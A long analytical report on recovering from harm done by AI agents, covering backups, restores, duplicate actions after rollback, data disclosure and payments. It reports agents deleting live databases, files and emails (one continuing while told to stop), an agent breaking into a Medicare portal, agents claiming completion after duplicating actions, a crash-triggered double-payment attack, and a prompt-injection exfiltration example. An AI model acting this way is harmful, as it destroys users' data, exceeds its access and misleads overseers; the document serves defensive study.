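Grigorev had assumed that automatic backups would survive the loss of the database, and he had never tested a full restore. He now has backups that Terraform does not manage, including versioned copies in a separate storage service. Every night an automated job takes 20 to 30 minutes to create a new database from the latest backup, then counts the rows in one table to check that it works. A safety case needs this sort of trial restore, although a successful count shows only that the database opens and that one table is readable.

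Grigorev also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He notes that anyone with the right access can turn it off with a command, so it guards against accidents but not against someone determined to delete the data. Perhaps his most effective change was to remove Claude's permission to run Terraform commands. He now reads each plan and runs it himself.

### Less certain cases

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website in July 2026. While reworking some pages, the agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command needs a temporary "shadow" database, which it empties before use, and the agent gave it the live one.

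This reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the outdated instructions for rebuilding the database didn't include them. The agent stopped and reported the damage within minutes. The developer recovered part of the content from backups and other sources, then had to rebuild the site and fill in the rest. The account is technically plausible, but its only source is a Reddit post.

A second Reddit post, since deleted, alleged the loss of 48,218 files in September. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. But the folder of copies contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. When the agent deleted an old set of copies, the deletion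 followed the junctions to the live files.

The deletion also erased the contents and history stored in the project's Git repository, though Git could still list thousands of file names. Git normally keeps a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project, so a command that deletes the project can delete the history too. A copy on another server would have survived, and commenters criticised the developer for not having one. It is unknown whether the developer recovered the files by other means.

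TechRadar also reports that in February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted and archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, while she was telling it to stop. It had worked well on a small test inbox. The article doesn't report how many of the emails she got back.

The lost edit of the Swedish series *The Challenge* probably does not belong among AI agent accidents. The newspaper Aftonbladet first reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company had let an AI agent onto its server, and Tom's Hardware repeated the claim in a headline in October 2026. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the edit and that no AI was involved. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but it gave a definite finding against an anonymous claim.

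Recutting the season will take months. TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027 from the original date of 22 November given in Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

### Who restored what

The table includes two cases in which no AI agent is known to have been involved, because they show how a provider responded or how well a backup worked after the same kind of loss.

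| Case | Loss | What restored it | Who could restore it | Time taken | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies | Checkpoint rollback | The customer | About a day | Nothing reported |
| Terraform, February 2026 | Course database and its visible snapshots | A snapshot hidden from the customer | AWS staff | About 24 hours | Nothing reported |
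| Railway API request, 13 April 2026 (no agent mentioned) | Live database | Nothing, as far as is known | Nobody, according to Railway | No recovery reported | Apparently everything |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and its backups | A copy that Railway had kept | Railway staff | About three days | Nothing reported |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 (one Reddit post) | 22 tables | Backups and other sources | The developer | Not reported | Part of the content |
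| Claude Code, September 2026 (alleged) | 48,218 files and Git's history | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Law professor, 2026 | Syllabus and a year of notes | Dropbox | The user | Not reported | Nothing reported |
| *The Challenge*, 2026 (TV4 found no AI involvement) | Finished edit of a season | New edit from raw footage | The production team | Months | The original edit |

An entry of "Nothing reported" does not rule out lost data, because the owners announced that their data was back but none of them published a full check against the original. The column also leaves out what people lost before the data was restored. PocketOS has its records again, but its customers had to work without them on a busy Saturday.

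These rows can't give a reliable recovery rate because they cover only cases that reached the press or a public forum. A developer who restores a deleted file in a minute rarely writes about it, so few easy recoveries are reported. A company that loses customers' records for good may have legal reasons to keep quiet, and a company can't report a loss it hasn't noticed. The missing cases therefore include both the best outcomes and some of the worst, in unknown proportions.

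Publicity can also change the outcome, as it may have done for PocketOS. Early reports that the data has gone and the agent has apologised get more publicity than the recovery a few days later.

Single cases can still disprove general claims. Grigorev's refutes the idea that a cloud provider's automatic snapshots are safe from an agent because the provider makes them. But single cases can't show how often recovery succeeds. Hosting companies could measure that much better, because they can count every deleted volume, request for help and restore, including those that nobody posts about.

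## Noticing damage in time, restoring over later work and resuming

People usually notice a deleted database quickly because the programs that use it stop working, but a wrong edit leaves those programs running. If the online shop's agent changes 200 postcodes to valid postcodes in other towns, the database accepts them and the label program prints them. The first sign of trouble may be a parcel that never arrives, and by then the last clean backup may have expired.

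### Errors that nobody sees

Models often make silent errors when they edit documents over a long period. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of editing tasks in 52 fields, including coding, crystallography and music notation. Even the frontier models in the test, such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. The errors were sparse but severe, and they compounded. Newer models may do better, but finding the first few edits correct still gives a user little reason to trust the twentieth.

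An agent's own report is an unreliable way to notice damage. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on 25,930 simulated tasks in which network faults could cause an action to happen twice. Agents that had duplicated an action still reported the task as completed in 90% of cases.

Deletions can also go unnoticed. In *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project*, a Railway customer describes discovering that two volumes were missing when a deployment failed in August 2026. The customer had no record of deleting them. By then, Railway's system no longer listed any soft-deleted volumes that the customer could restore.

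### How long a clean copy lasts

A hosting company's retention schedule shows how much time staff have to notice an error. Railway keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days, and a customer can turn on all three. Suppose the shop turned them all on long ago, and its agent then corrupts the postcodes in a single afternoon.

| Staff find the damage after | Daily copies | Weekly copies | Monthly copies | Work that a full restore erases |
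|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | All damaged | At least one clean | At least two clean | 10 to 17 days |
| 40 days | All damaged | All damaged | At least one clean | 40 to 70 days |
| 100 days | All damaged | All damaged | All damaged | No clean copy to restore |

If a user notices the mistake after 10 days, every daily copy dates from after it. Railway also makes weekly copies, so it made one in the week before the mistake. Restoring that copy erases all changes from the ten days since the mistake and from up to seven days before it. After 40 days, only the monthly copies go back far enough, and the newest clean one may date from as much as 30 days before the mistake. After 100 days, the oldest remaining copy is at most 89 days old, so it dates from at least 11 days after the mistake.

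The schedule guarantees a clean copy for only 59 days after a mistake, because the last monthly copy made before the mistake can be up to 30 days older than it, and Railway deletes that copy at 89 days. Between 59 and 89 days, whether a clean copy still exists depends on when the monthly copies were made. If staff find the damage after 75 days, they need a monthly copy between 75 and 89 days old. With copies 30 days apart, the chance of having one is about 47%.

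Railway keeps roughly four weeks of history, so point-in-time recovery greatly reduces the loss if staff find the damage within that time. If they found it after 10 days, the shop could recover the correct postcodes and keep every order, but after 40 days the history would no longer go back as far as the mistake.

Staff also have to know which minute to restore to. If nobody recorded when the agent ran, staff can restore the data to the midpoint of the four weeks, check the postcodes, and repeat this on whichever half contains the change. Ten restores are enough to find the right hour. This works only if someone can recognise a wrong postcode. Checking a log of the agent's commands would be much quicker.

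Restoring an older volume backup on Railway may delete newer ones, but Railway's documentation is inconsistent about this. The PostgreSQL guide says that the restore removes them, while the general page on backups says that they stay on the previous volume. Staff who go back too far should therefore check that volume before deleting it.

### A 48-hour undo over a weekend

Railway's 48-hour undo for deleted volumes gives people much less time than its backup schedule does. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday, the undo period ends at 18:00 on Sunday, and an employee who arrives at 09:00 on Monday is 15 hours too late. The period would have to last at least 63 hours to cover that weekend, or 87 if Monday is a public holiday.

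The email that Railway sends when a volume is deleted could alert someone during the weekend, if it arrives and someone reads it. In *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window*, prabhuthedev03 (2026) reported accidentally deleting a production volume and still not having the email about 15 minutes later. The email may only have been slow, but a customer without the link has to wait for support while the 48 hours pass.

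The customer also can't easily inspect the data during that time. According to an automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a deleted volume is effectively frozen, so attaching it to a service or browsing its files does not work normally. The customer in that thread had tried to reach the data that way and eventually did without the data, which was only development data.

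### Restoring over other people's work

Even a restore to exactly the right moment can destroy work that people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files. An agent edited a file, in some cases another person then edited it too, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit with three methods:

- a whole-file restore, which puts back the saved copy whatever has happened since
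- a guarded restore, which puts back the saved copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did
- a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the file as it is now, and tries to remove only the agent's change.

They used four versions of the text, with different character sets and line endings, in four situations. This gave 48 observations. The table covers 36 of them, and in every cell all four versions gave the same result.

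| After the agent's edit | Whole-file restore | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased that person's work | Changed nothing | Removed the agent's edit and kept the person's |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased that person's work | Changed nothing | Changed nothing |

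In the other 12 observations, the software could not save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit.

When a restore method leaves the file unchanged, the later work is safe but the agent's mistake remains, and a person has to separate the two. No method separated them automatically when both edits were on the same line. These results follow from how the methods work, so they don't show how often people lose work in practice. The writers also took turns editing, and nobody tested what happens if someone saves the file during a restore.

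Undoing an agent's action in a database can also delete later work. In another test, an agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by dropping the table. The row was lost in both trials, but the database matched its original state exactly, so a company that checks a restore only by comparing the result with the original would record a success. To detect the loss, staff have to include work done after the mistake in a trial restore and check that it is still there.

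Trying to roll back an agent's change can undo someone else's. When a colleague had committed work on top of the agent's commit, the usual Git command to go back one version removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on disk, so the work was recoverable. *ACRFence* also lists a complaint from Cursor users that undoing one agent's checkpoint reverted the work of unrelated agents.

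The most precise method in these tests reversed a change to one database row. The researchers saved the old value beforehand and put it back only if the row still held the value the agent had written. This restored the row even when someone had since edited a different one. If someone had changed the same row, the command left the newer value in place. The shop could repair its postcodes this way, taking the old values from a copy restored beside the live database. Customers who had already corrected their addresses would keep their corrections.

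Atlassian, which makes project management software, had this problem in April 2022, though no AI agent was involved. A maintenance script permanently deleted the sites of 775 customers. The company had backups, but many customers shared the same systems, and restoring those systems completely would have erased everyone else's recent work. Staff had to restore the affected customers' data separately, and some customers waited up to two weeks.

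### Restores that don't work

Restores can also fail for technical reasons. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 describes a failed restore from June 2026. The live database behind a website for dental practices was empty, and the customer tried to restore a backup from 24 or 25 April. Each attempt created a new volume that never attached to the database, and Railway's system deleted it about 20 minutes later.

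Railway released a fix, but the next attempt failed too. An automated message then marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted for a while. On 20 June, after the customer complained, staff confirmed the fault and wrote that both backups were "fully intact". Five days later they reported that the backups contained no rows. The database had been emptied before Railway made the older backup, and nobody in the thread established the cause.

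Staff eventually rebuilt records for nine dental practices, along with reviews and bookings, from deleted data that was still on the disk. They could not rebuild some photo galleries and opening hours. The customer had spent more than two weeks waiting for a restore that would have produced an empty database. Each backup was about 1.1 GB, which may have made it look full, but PostgreSQL leaves deleted rows on disk until it clears them out, so a backup's size is weak evidence of what it contains.

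A trial restore could have revealed the problem before the customer needed the data. "A backup you have never restored is unverified," according to Railway's guide, which recommends regular practice restores. In a practice restore, the customer exports the database to a file, loads the file into a scratch database, compares each table's row count with that of the live database, and looks at some recent records. The customer also notes how long the restore took and how old the export was.

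The dental site shows two gaps in this procedure. Its live database was already empty, so comparing row counts would have shown a match, and only looking for particular records would have revealed the loss. The practice restore also loads an exported file, but the fault was in restoring volumes. A company has to rehearse the kind of restore it would use in an emergency.

### When the agent starts again

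If a user returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint and lets it continue, the agent loses its record of what it did after that point and may, for example, pay the same bill twice.

This is a form of the output commit problem, in which a restore can't take back what a system has already sent out. *ACRFence* traces it to Strom and Yemini's work on recovery in distributed systems (1985) and to a survey by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002). After a crash in a distributed system, where several programs exchange messages, recovery software can return the programs to earlier states that agree with one another. It can't do the same to a customer or bank that has already received a message. Before the system sends anything to the outside, it must therefore save enough information to return to a state that accounts for the message.

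One way to handle duplicate messages after a restart is to record every unpredictable input, such as the time or a random number, and feed them to the program again when it restarts. The program then repeats its steps and sends the same message with the same reference number, or idempotency key, so the recipient can discard the duplicate. This works only if the restarted program behaves exactly as it did before.

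An AI agent restored to a checkpoint might not reuse the reference number from its first attempt at a payment. In *ACRFence*'s example, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number, and the bank carries out the transfer. The agent then contacts a receipt-confirmation service that Bob controls. The service sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the software automatically restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries to pay Bob again, but makes up a different reference number. The bank finds no match and treats the request as a new payment, so Bob receives $1,000 in total.

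Each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records, and Bob could crash the agent again to collect a third. The researchers blame the variability of language models, which can produce different text from the same starting point even with their randomness turned off. Another, simpler cause in this example is that the first reference number was random and the restore erased the agent's only record of it. An ordinary program that generated a new random number after each restart would also pay twice.

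The researchers tested the attack with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B. The agent produced a duplicate in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one, so the restore caused the duplicates. But the bank and other services were simulated, and the researchers placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action, which forced the agent to repeat it. The result shows that a restore can cause duplicates when a checkpoint falls there, but not how often this happens to real users. The researchers also found that a restore can bring back a one-time approval that the agent has already used, unless the service receiving it keeps its own record of used approvals.

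### Repeated actions in agent frameworks

Outside that test, the same researchers found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in all 12 of the frameworks they surveyed for building or running agents, including CrewAI sending emails again and n8n charging customers repeatedly after a retry. Most of the reports are user complaints, and some involve ordinary retries or agents working in parallel, with no restore.

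Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks. Most of the tests used simple, predictable programs in place of a language model, so any repeated action in those tests came from the framework. LangGraph did not repeat completed work when a run paused for a person's approval and then continued, but it did when Khan killed the program and restarted it. A developer who tested only the pause would miss the repetition after a crash.

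According to CrewAI's documentation, a restore resumes "without re-running completed work", but Khan found that completed steps ran again. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that steps may repeat and tells them to make repeats safe. With pydantic-graph, a run that crashed mid-step could not resume, which avoids duplicates but leaves the job unfinished. If a company moves an agent from one framework to another, a payment step that was safe in the old one may run twice in the new one.

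Khan also returned to an approval point in LangGraph and gave a different answer. LangGraph stored the new answer but used the old one. A manager who approved a payment, then went back and refused it, could therefore find that the agent still treated it as approved. The fault appeared in all five releases Khan tested.

### Recovery without a restore

An agent can also do harm when it tries to recover from its own error without returning to a checkpoint. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. The agents wrote blocks of code that performed several actions, such as adding a product to a cart, saving an address and placing an order. If the third action failed, the first two had already taken effect, but the agent often rewrote and reran the whole block.

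In a sample of 200 possible cases, the researchers found 143 in which some actions had definitely taken effect and the outcome was clear. In 30 of these, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Adjusted for the sampling method, this is about 25% of such cases, with a margin of error from 16% to 34%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. In others, the agent emptied a cart the user had filled beforehand or ordered a product nobody had asked for.

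Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping application, and most involved older models or one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to today's strongest agents. The sample still shows that watching for repeated actions is not enough. A simple rule that flagged repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm, because it missed mistakes that didn't involve a repeated call.

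Stronger models are much more careful when they know that something went wrong. In Li's tests, a service sometimes completed a request but the confirmation was lost. The six frontier models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in only 0.5% of these cases, because they usually checked before trying again. They had a timeout message to prompt that check, but a restored agent doesn't, because the restore has removed the record of both the payment and the error from its session.

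Reference numbers, or keys, also work well if the agent keeps them. In Li's tests of requests that arrived late, agents retried with their original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. Those agents could look the key up because they still had their whole session. After a crash, agents often could not or did not look it up. Trofimov and Novikov cite a study called Rubicon, in which agents made up new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. The key therefore has to be stored where the restore does not touch it, and the software around the agent has to attach it.

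### Telling a repeat from a new request

*ACRFence* proposes a more general remedy. A program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and dates. If the agent tried to pay Bob $500 again, the program would return the bank's original reply without contacting the bank. If the agent tried to pay someone else, the program would block the call until the user confirmed that the change was deliberate.

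The researchers have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or that an attacker could fool it. The model would also have to recognise when a person really does want to pay Bob $500 twice, which Trofimov and Novikov's data suggest is hard. They calculated the effect of a rule that treats any call with the same content as an earlier one as a repeat. The rule would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared the calls. In 30 of the confirmed cases, it would also have matched actions that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart that the agent had just emptied.

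Until someone has tested a better rule, the user can do the comparison before letting a restored agent continue. In the shop's case, the user would read the bank statement, the courier's bookings and the sent folder for the period the restore erased, and tell the agent what it has already done.

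## Sent messages and disclosed data

A user who reads the sent folder before restarting an agent may find an email that should not have been sent. Suppose the online shop's agent was meant to send the courier tomorrow's delivery list but attached the full customer file. The shop can restore its database, files and the agent's session to the minute before the email, but the courier will still have every customer's name, address and order history.

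The confinement premise usually fails for information because disclosure puts an extra copy in someone else's hands. The shop can put back a record that an agent deletes, but restoring its own systems has no effect on a disclosed copy, on what the courier's staff remember, or on anything they have done since, such as telephoning a customer.

### Undo send and message recall

Gmail's "Undo" button cancels an email before Gmail sends it. The feature delays each message for a few seconds, and Gmail can't recall a message once it has gone, according to the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail*. Users can choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*). The default is five seconds, and a cancelled message reopens as a draft (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*).

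An undo within those seconds is complete because no recipient has received anything. But a person has to spot the mistake almost at once, which is unlikely when an agent is answering customers overnight. The University of Alaska also warns that the option may be missing outside the web version of Gmail, so it may not cover messages an agent sends through other software.

Email recall starts after delivery and depends on the recipient's mail system. In Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, the sender's email program sends a recall message to everyone who received the original. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the service intercepts this message and tries for up to 24 hours to permanently delete the original from each mailbox. It can delete messages the recipient has already read, unless an administrator has turned that off.

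Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports an average success rate above 90%, compared with 40% for the older version of recall. A recall counts as successful if the message is removed from the mailbox. The newer version succeeds more often partly because it can remove messages that people have already read. In those cases, the sender gets a report of success even though the recipient knows the contents.

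Some copies also remain after a successful recall. Microsoft can't recall a message that a recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule, and lawyers can still find a recalled message by searching a mailbox under a legal hold.

Until August 2026, Exchange Online could recall messages only within one organisation. Recall now extends to other organisations on Microsoft 365, but only if the receiving organisation turns on the feature, which is off by default, and adds the sender's organisation to its list of approved senders (Microsoft, *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*, 2026). For messages delivered outside Microsoft 365, "nothing can be done", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging*.

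| Recipient's mailbox | What the sender can do after delivery |
|---|---|
| Same organisation, on Exchange Online | Recall the message, usually with success |
| Another Microsoft 365 organisation that has approved the sender | Recall the message |
| Another Microsoft 365 organisation that hasn't | Ask the recipient to delete it |
| Any other mail service | Ask the recipient to delete it |

An agent that writes only to colleagues therefore has a partial remedy for a misdirected email, but one that writes to customers has almost none, because customers' personal mailboxes are mostly in the last row.

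### Posts that people have already read

The company can't even list the recipients of a public post. If the shop's agent answers a complaint on social media and includes the customer's home address, the shop can delete the post within the hour. But readers can remember the address or keep a screenshot, and an archive or search engine may have stored a copy, so the post still counts as irreversible under the rules of Waghmare and Sufi.

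Deleting the post quickly still helps. If 50 people read it in the first hour and another 950 would have read it by the next day, deleting it after an hour keeps the address from those 950. The first 50 have already seen the address, though, and one of them may be the person the customer least wanted to have it. A correction has a similar limit, because it may not reach the people who saw the original.

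### A key in a public repository

Software developers deal with leaked access keys so often that they have a standard procedure for them. Suppose the shop keeps its label program in a public repository on GitHub, a site that hosts Git projects. The agent fixes a fault, writes the courier's access key into the program file and pushes the commit. The developer notices an hour later.

Deleting the line and committing again removes the key from the newest version, but Git keeps the older version in its history. The developer can rewrite that history with a special tool and force GitHub to accept the result. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that even then, the key stays in every clone (a full copy on someone's computer) and every fork (a separate copy on GitHub under another owner). Anyone who knows the old commit's identifier may also be able to open that commit in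 a cached page, and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) may still refer to it.

GitHub can remove the cached pages and the references in pull requests, but it can't remove the key from other people's clones. The developer has to ask the owner of each fork to remove it, and GitHub doesn't provide their contact details. A colleague whose clone predates the clean-up can also put the key back by updating the clone and pushing as usual. The clean-up can draw attention to the key, because someone with an older clone can compare the two histories and see what the developer removed.

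GitHub therefore tells developers to revoke or replace the key first, and says this may be all they need to do. Once the courier rejects the old key, the number of copies doesn't matter much.

Revocation is compensation, so it doesn't undo what anyone did with the key earlier. If a stranger copied the key at 2:10 and the courier cancels it at 3:30, the stranger had 80 minutes to book collections and download delivery addresses. Any bookings remain in place after the cancellation, and the stranger still has any addresses they downloaded. The shop has to ask the courier for a record of how the key was used during that time and install a new key wherever its own programs used the old one.

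### How often people revoke leaked keys

A leaked credential can be revoked, but it stays usable until someone does so. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, also retested a set of credentials that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

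Credentials left on live websites also stay exposed for a long time. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced verified credentials through nine snapshots of a large web archive and found that they stayed public for 12 months on average, and in one case for 60. The number of active credentials fell by only 10% in the first month. The sample is small relative to the search, at 1,748 credentials in a crawl of 10 million pages, according to *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026). The researchers also caution that a credential may disappear from the data because its owner revoked it, even if the website still exposes it.

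Agents contribute to these leaks. GitGuardian measured a leak rate of 3.2% in commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The rate seems to be the number of secrets per commit, since the 1.5% matches the year's total of secrets divided by its roughly 1.94 billion commits. A single commit with five keys would therefore count five times.

The comparison doesn't show that the agent caused the difference, because projects built with AI help may use more outside services, each with its own key. GitGuardian also stresses that a person still decides what to accept and push. But a developer who lets an agent commit and push unattended no longer makes that decision, and will probably take longer to notice a leaked key.

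### Data that nobody can reissue

Revoking a disclosed key works because the key is useful only while some system accepts it, and the system's owner can stop accepting it. No one can do the same for a disclosed diagnosis, because it is sensitive for being true and a hospital can't replace a patient's medical history.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several earlier Australian data breaches, none of which it attributes to an AI agent. In July 2026 the energy company Origin lost the card and bank account details of about 900,000 customers. Banks can replace those cards and account numbers at a known cost, but no institution can replace the health claims data of about 9.7 million people that the health insurer Medibank lost in 2022.

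Many leaked files contain both kinds of data.

| Disclosed data | What someone can replace | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | The key | Anything done with it before revocation |
| Card number | The card | Past charges, which the bank may refund |
| Passport | The document and its number | Name, date of birth and photograph |
| Home address | Nothing, short of moving house | The address |
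| Medical record | Nothing | The whole record |
| Trade secret | Nothing | A competitor's knowledge of it |

Disclosure is hardest to reverse for a trade secret, because its value depends on competitors not knowing it. If a shop's agent sends a supplier's confidential price list to a rival, the shop can apologise and the supplier can change its prices, but the rival still knows what the supplier was willing to accept. Medical records stay sensitive for decades, so a thief can keep them and demand money later.

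GitHub's support policy makes the same distinction. Its staff help remove sensitive data only when they decide that replacing credentials can't deal with the risk. They expect the owner of a key to revoke it, whereas a file of patients' names is worth removing because there is no better remedy.

### Disclosure through reading

An agent can disclose data by opening a web page, without sending a message or publishing anything. To open the page, it sends the page's address to the computer that hosts the site, and the address can include data such as a search term or a customer number. The site's owner can record the whole address, even if the page does not exist.

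An agent can disclose data unintentionally. For example, a customer asks the shop whether a lamp is safe for someone with epilepsy, and the agent searches the web for the customer's name together with the condition, which gives both to the search company. An attacker can also cause a disclosure through prompt injection. A complaint might contain a planted instruction to "check the parcel's status" at a web address that ends with the customer's name and postcode, on a site the attacker controls.

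A tool that fetches web pages is often labeled read-only, which is accurate in that it changes nothing on the user's computer. Waghmare and Sufi put the basic fetch tool in R0, the class for calls with no effect. To catch leaks, they also track the whole session. Once an agent has read any data, they treat every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

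They applied this rule to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could tell which action had carried it out. The session rule would have required approval before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that separates reads from writes would have required it in 18. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating a web request as a possible leak, and when the researchers counted such requests as ordinary reading, the session rule's total also fell to 18.

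Across 1,209 harmless runs, the session rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simpler rule. But it may not stop every attack. The researchers left out 18 other successful attacks because they couldn't tie them to one action, and a user who sees a request to open a web page may well approve it.

Searching outgoing text for the secret is a weaker check, because an agent often rewrites what it reads. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a service failure by reading logs that contain a key, then summarises them in a note for the team's chat channel. Every step is normal for the job, but the summary may include the key, possibly in a form that a search for the exact key would miss. If there is no record of which sources the agent used for the summary, the company may not learn that it needs to revoke the key.

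### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed files on an Australian government website without permission. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

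According to OpenAI's later email, the agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI wrote that its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up continuing access. This is OpenAI's account of its own agent, though TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the Australian government also said it believed no personal information had been accessed.

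Nobody in Australia noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old evaluation and training runs, but waited almost a month before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used it.

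A rollback could have changed very little. The only known alteration to the server was the test file, which staff could delete by hand or remove by restoring an earlier copy of the server. But that copy would contain the same vulnerability, which existed before the agent arrived. If the server kept its access logs on the same disk, a restore might also have erased evidence that the investigators needed.

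The files that the agent read were by then in OpenAI's records, so restoring systems in Canberra could not have removed them. Rewinding the agent's session would not necessarily have removed them either, because a company may keep the full record of a run after a rewind. In this case the record was useful because OpenAI discovered the breach by reading it. If OpenAI had deleted all records of the run as soon as it ended, Services Australia would have been left with an open vulnerability and no warning.

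Services Australia could still repair the flaw and change any settings whose exposure made the server easier to attack. Like revoking a key, both steps protect against future misuse, and both would have helped more in June than in September. The harm seems to have been limited because of which files the agent opened and because the company it belonged to eventually emailed to report what had happened, which a thief using the same flaw would not have done.

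### Harmless disclosures, contracts and deletion requests

Companies can reply that most disclosures don't matter much. A customer who is emailed the wrong opening hours is not harmed, and many leaked documents are never read by anyone interested in them. This is a reasonable argument about severity, and it supports letting an agent send routine messages if the agent can't also read medical records or secret keys. The evidence for it is a list of what the agent can read and whom it can contact, and a successful restore doesn't strengthen that evidence.

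It is also hard to judge from one message whether a disclosure is harmless. An agent may send a customer's address, a delivery date and a note that the customer is away until Friday in separate emails that each look fine, but a burglar who read all three could work out when the house is empty.

A contract helps more when the recipient is known. The shop's courier already handles customers' addresses and may have agreed to keep them confidential, use them only for deliveries and delete them on request. If the shop reports the wrong attachment within an hour, a cooperative courier can delete the email before most of its staff have seen it. The courier also has a reason to comply, because it could lose the contract and face a claim for damages if it misused the file. This considerably lowers the chance of harm, and may be enough for an ordinary customer list.

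Deletion by the courier differs from restoration in ways that affect a safety case. After restoring its own database, the shop can compare the result with the original. It can't inspect the courier's systems, so it has to rely on the courier's assurance that the file is gone. The courier may also be mistaken, because its nightly backups will have copied the mailbox and may keep the file recoverable for weeks or months after the email is deleted.

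Data can also survive in AI agents on the receiving side. *Always-On Agents* describes deletion requests that only partly propagate and deleted records that persist in material derived from them. If the courier's assistant read the email and saved a summary of the shop's customers in its memory, the summary would remain after the email was deleted.

Damages are compensation too, and they may not go to the people who were harmed. The courier might pay the shop for a breach of confidence, while the customer whose address reached a violent former partner still has to move. Contracts also don't bind recipients who never agreed to them, such as a stranger who copied a public post or the owner of a site that logged a web request. A company can use a contract as evidence only if it restricted the agent in advance to recipients bound by one.

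## Payments, orders and other dealings with outside parties

Someone who receives money by mistake can return it, unlike a secret, but the payer can't reverse the payment alone. If the online shop's agent pays the wrong supplier, restoring the shop's accounts from a snapshot erases the shop's record of the payment, but the supplier still has the money. The supplier can choose to return it, or a court or a rule that binds both sides can require its return.

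Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software that rewinds changes made by agents, told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo.

### Cards, instant transfers and blockchains

How easily a payer can recover a payment depends partly on the payment method. Card payments are the easiest to reverse without the seller's agreement. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, and the bank can take the money back from the seller through a chargeback. The seller can contest this with evidence, such as proof of delivery, but the bank has often refunded the customer by then, according to Mekkaoui's *Chargebacks*.

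The time limit depends on the card network and the kind of complaint. Spark's *Payment Finality*, a guide from a payments company, gives 120 days, while Eco, which also sells payment services, gives 60 to 180 days.

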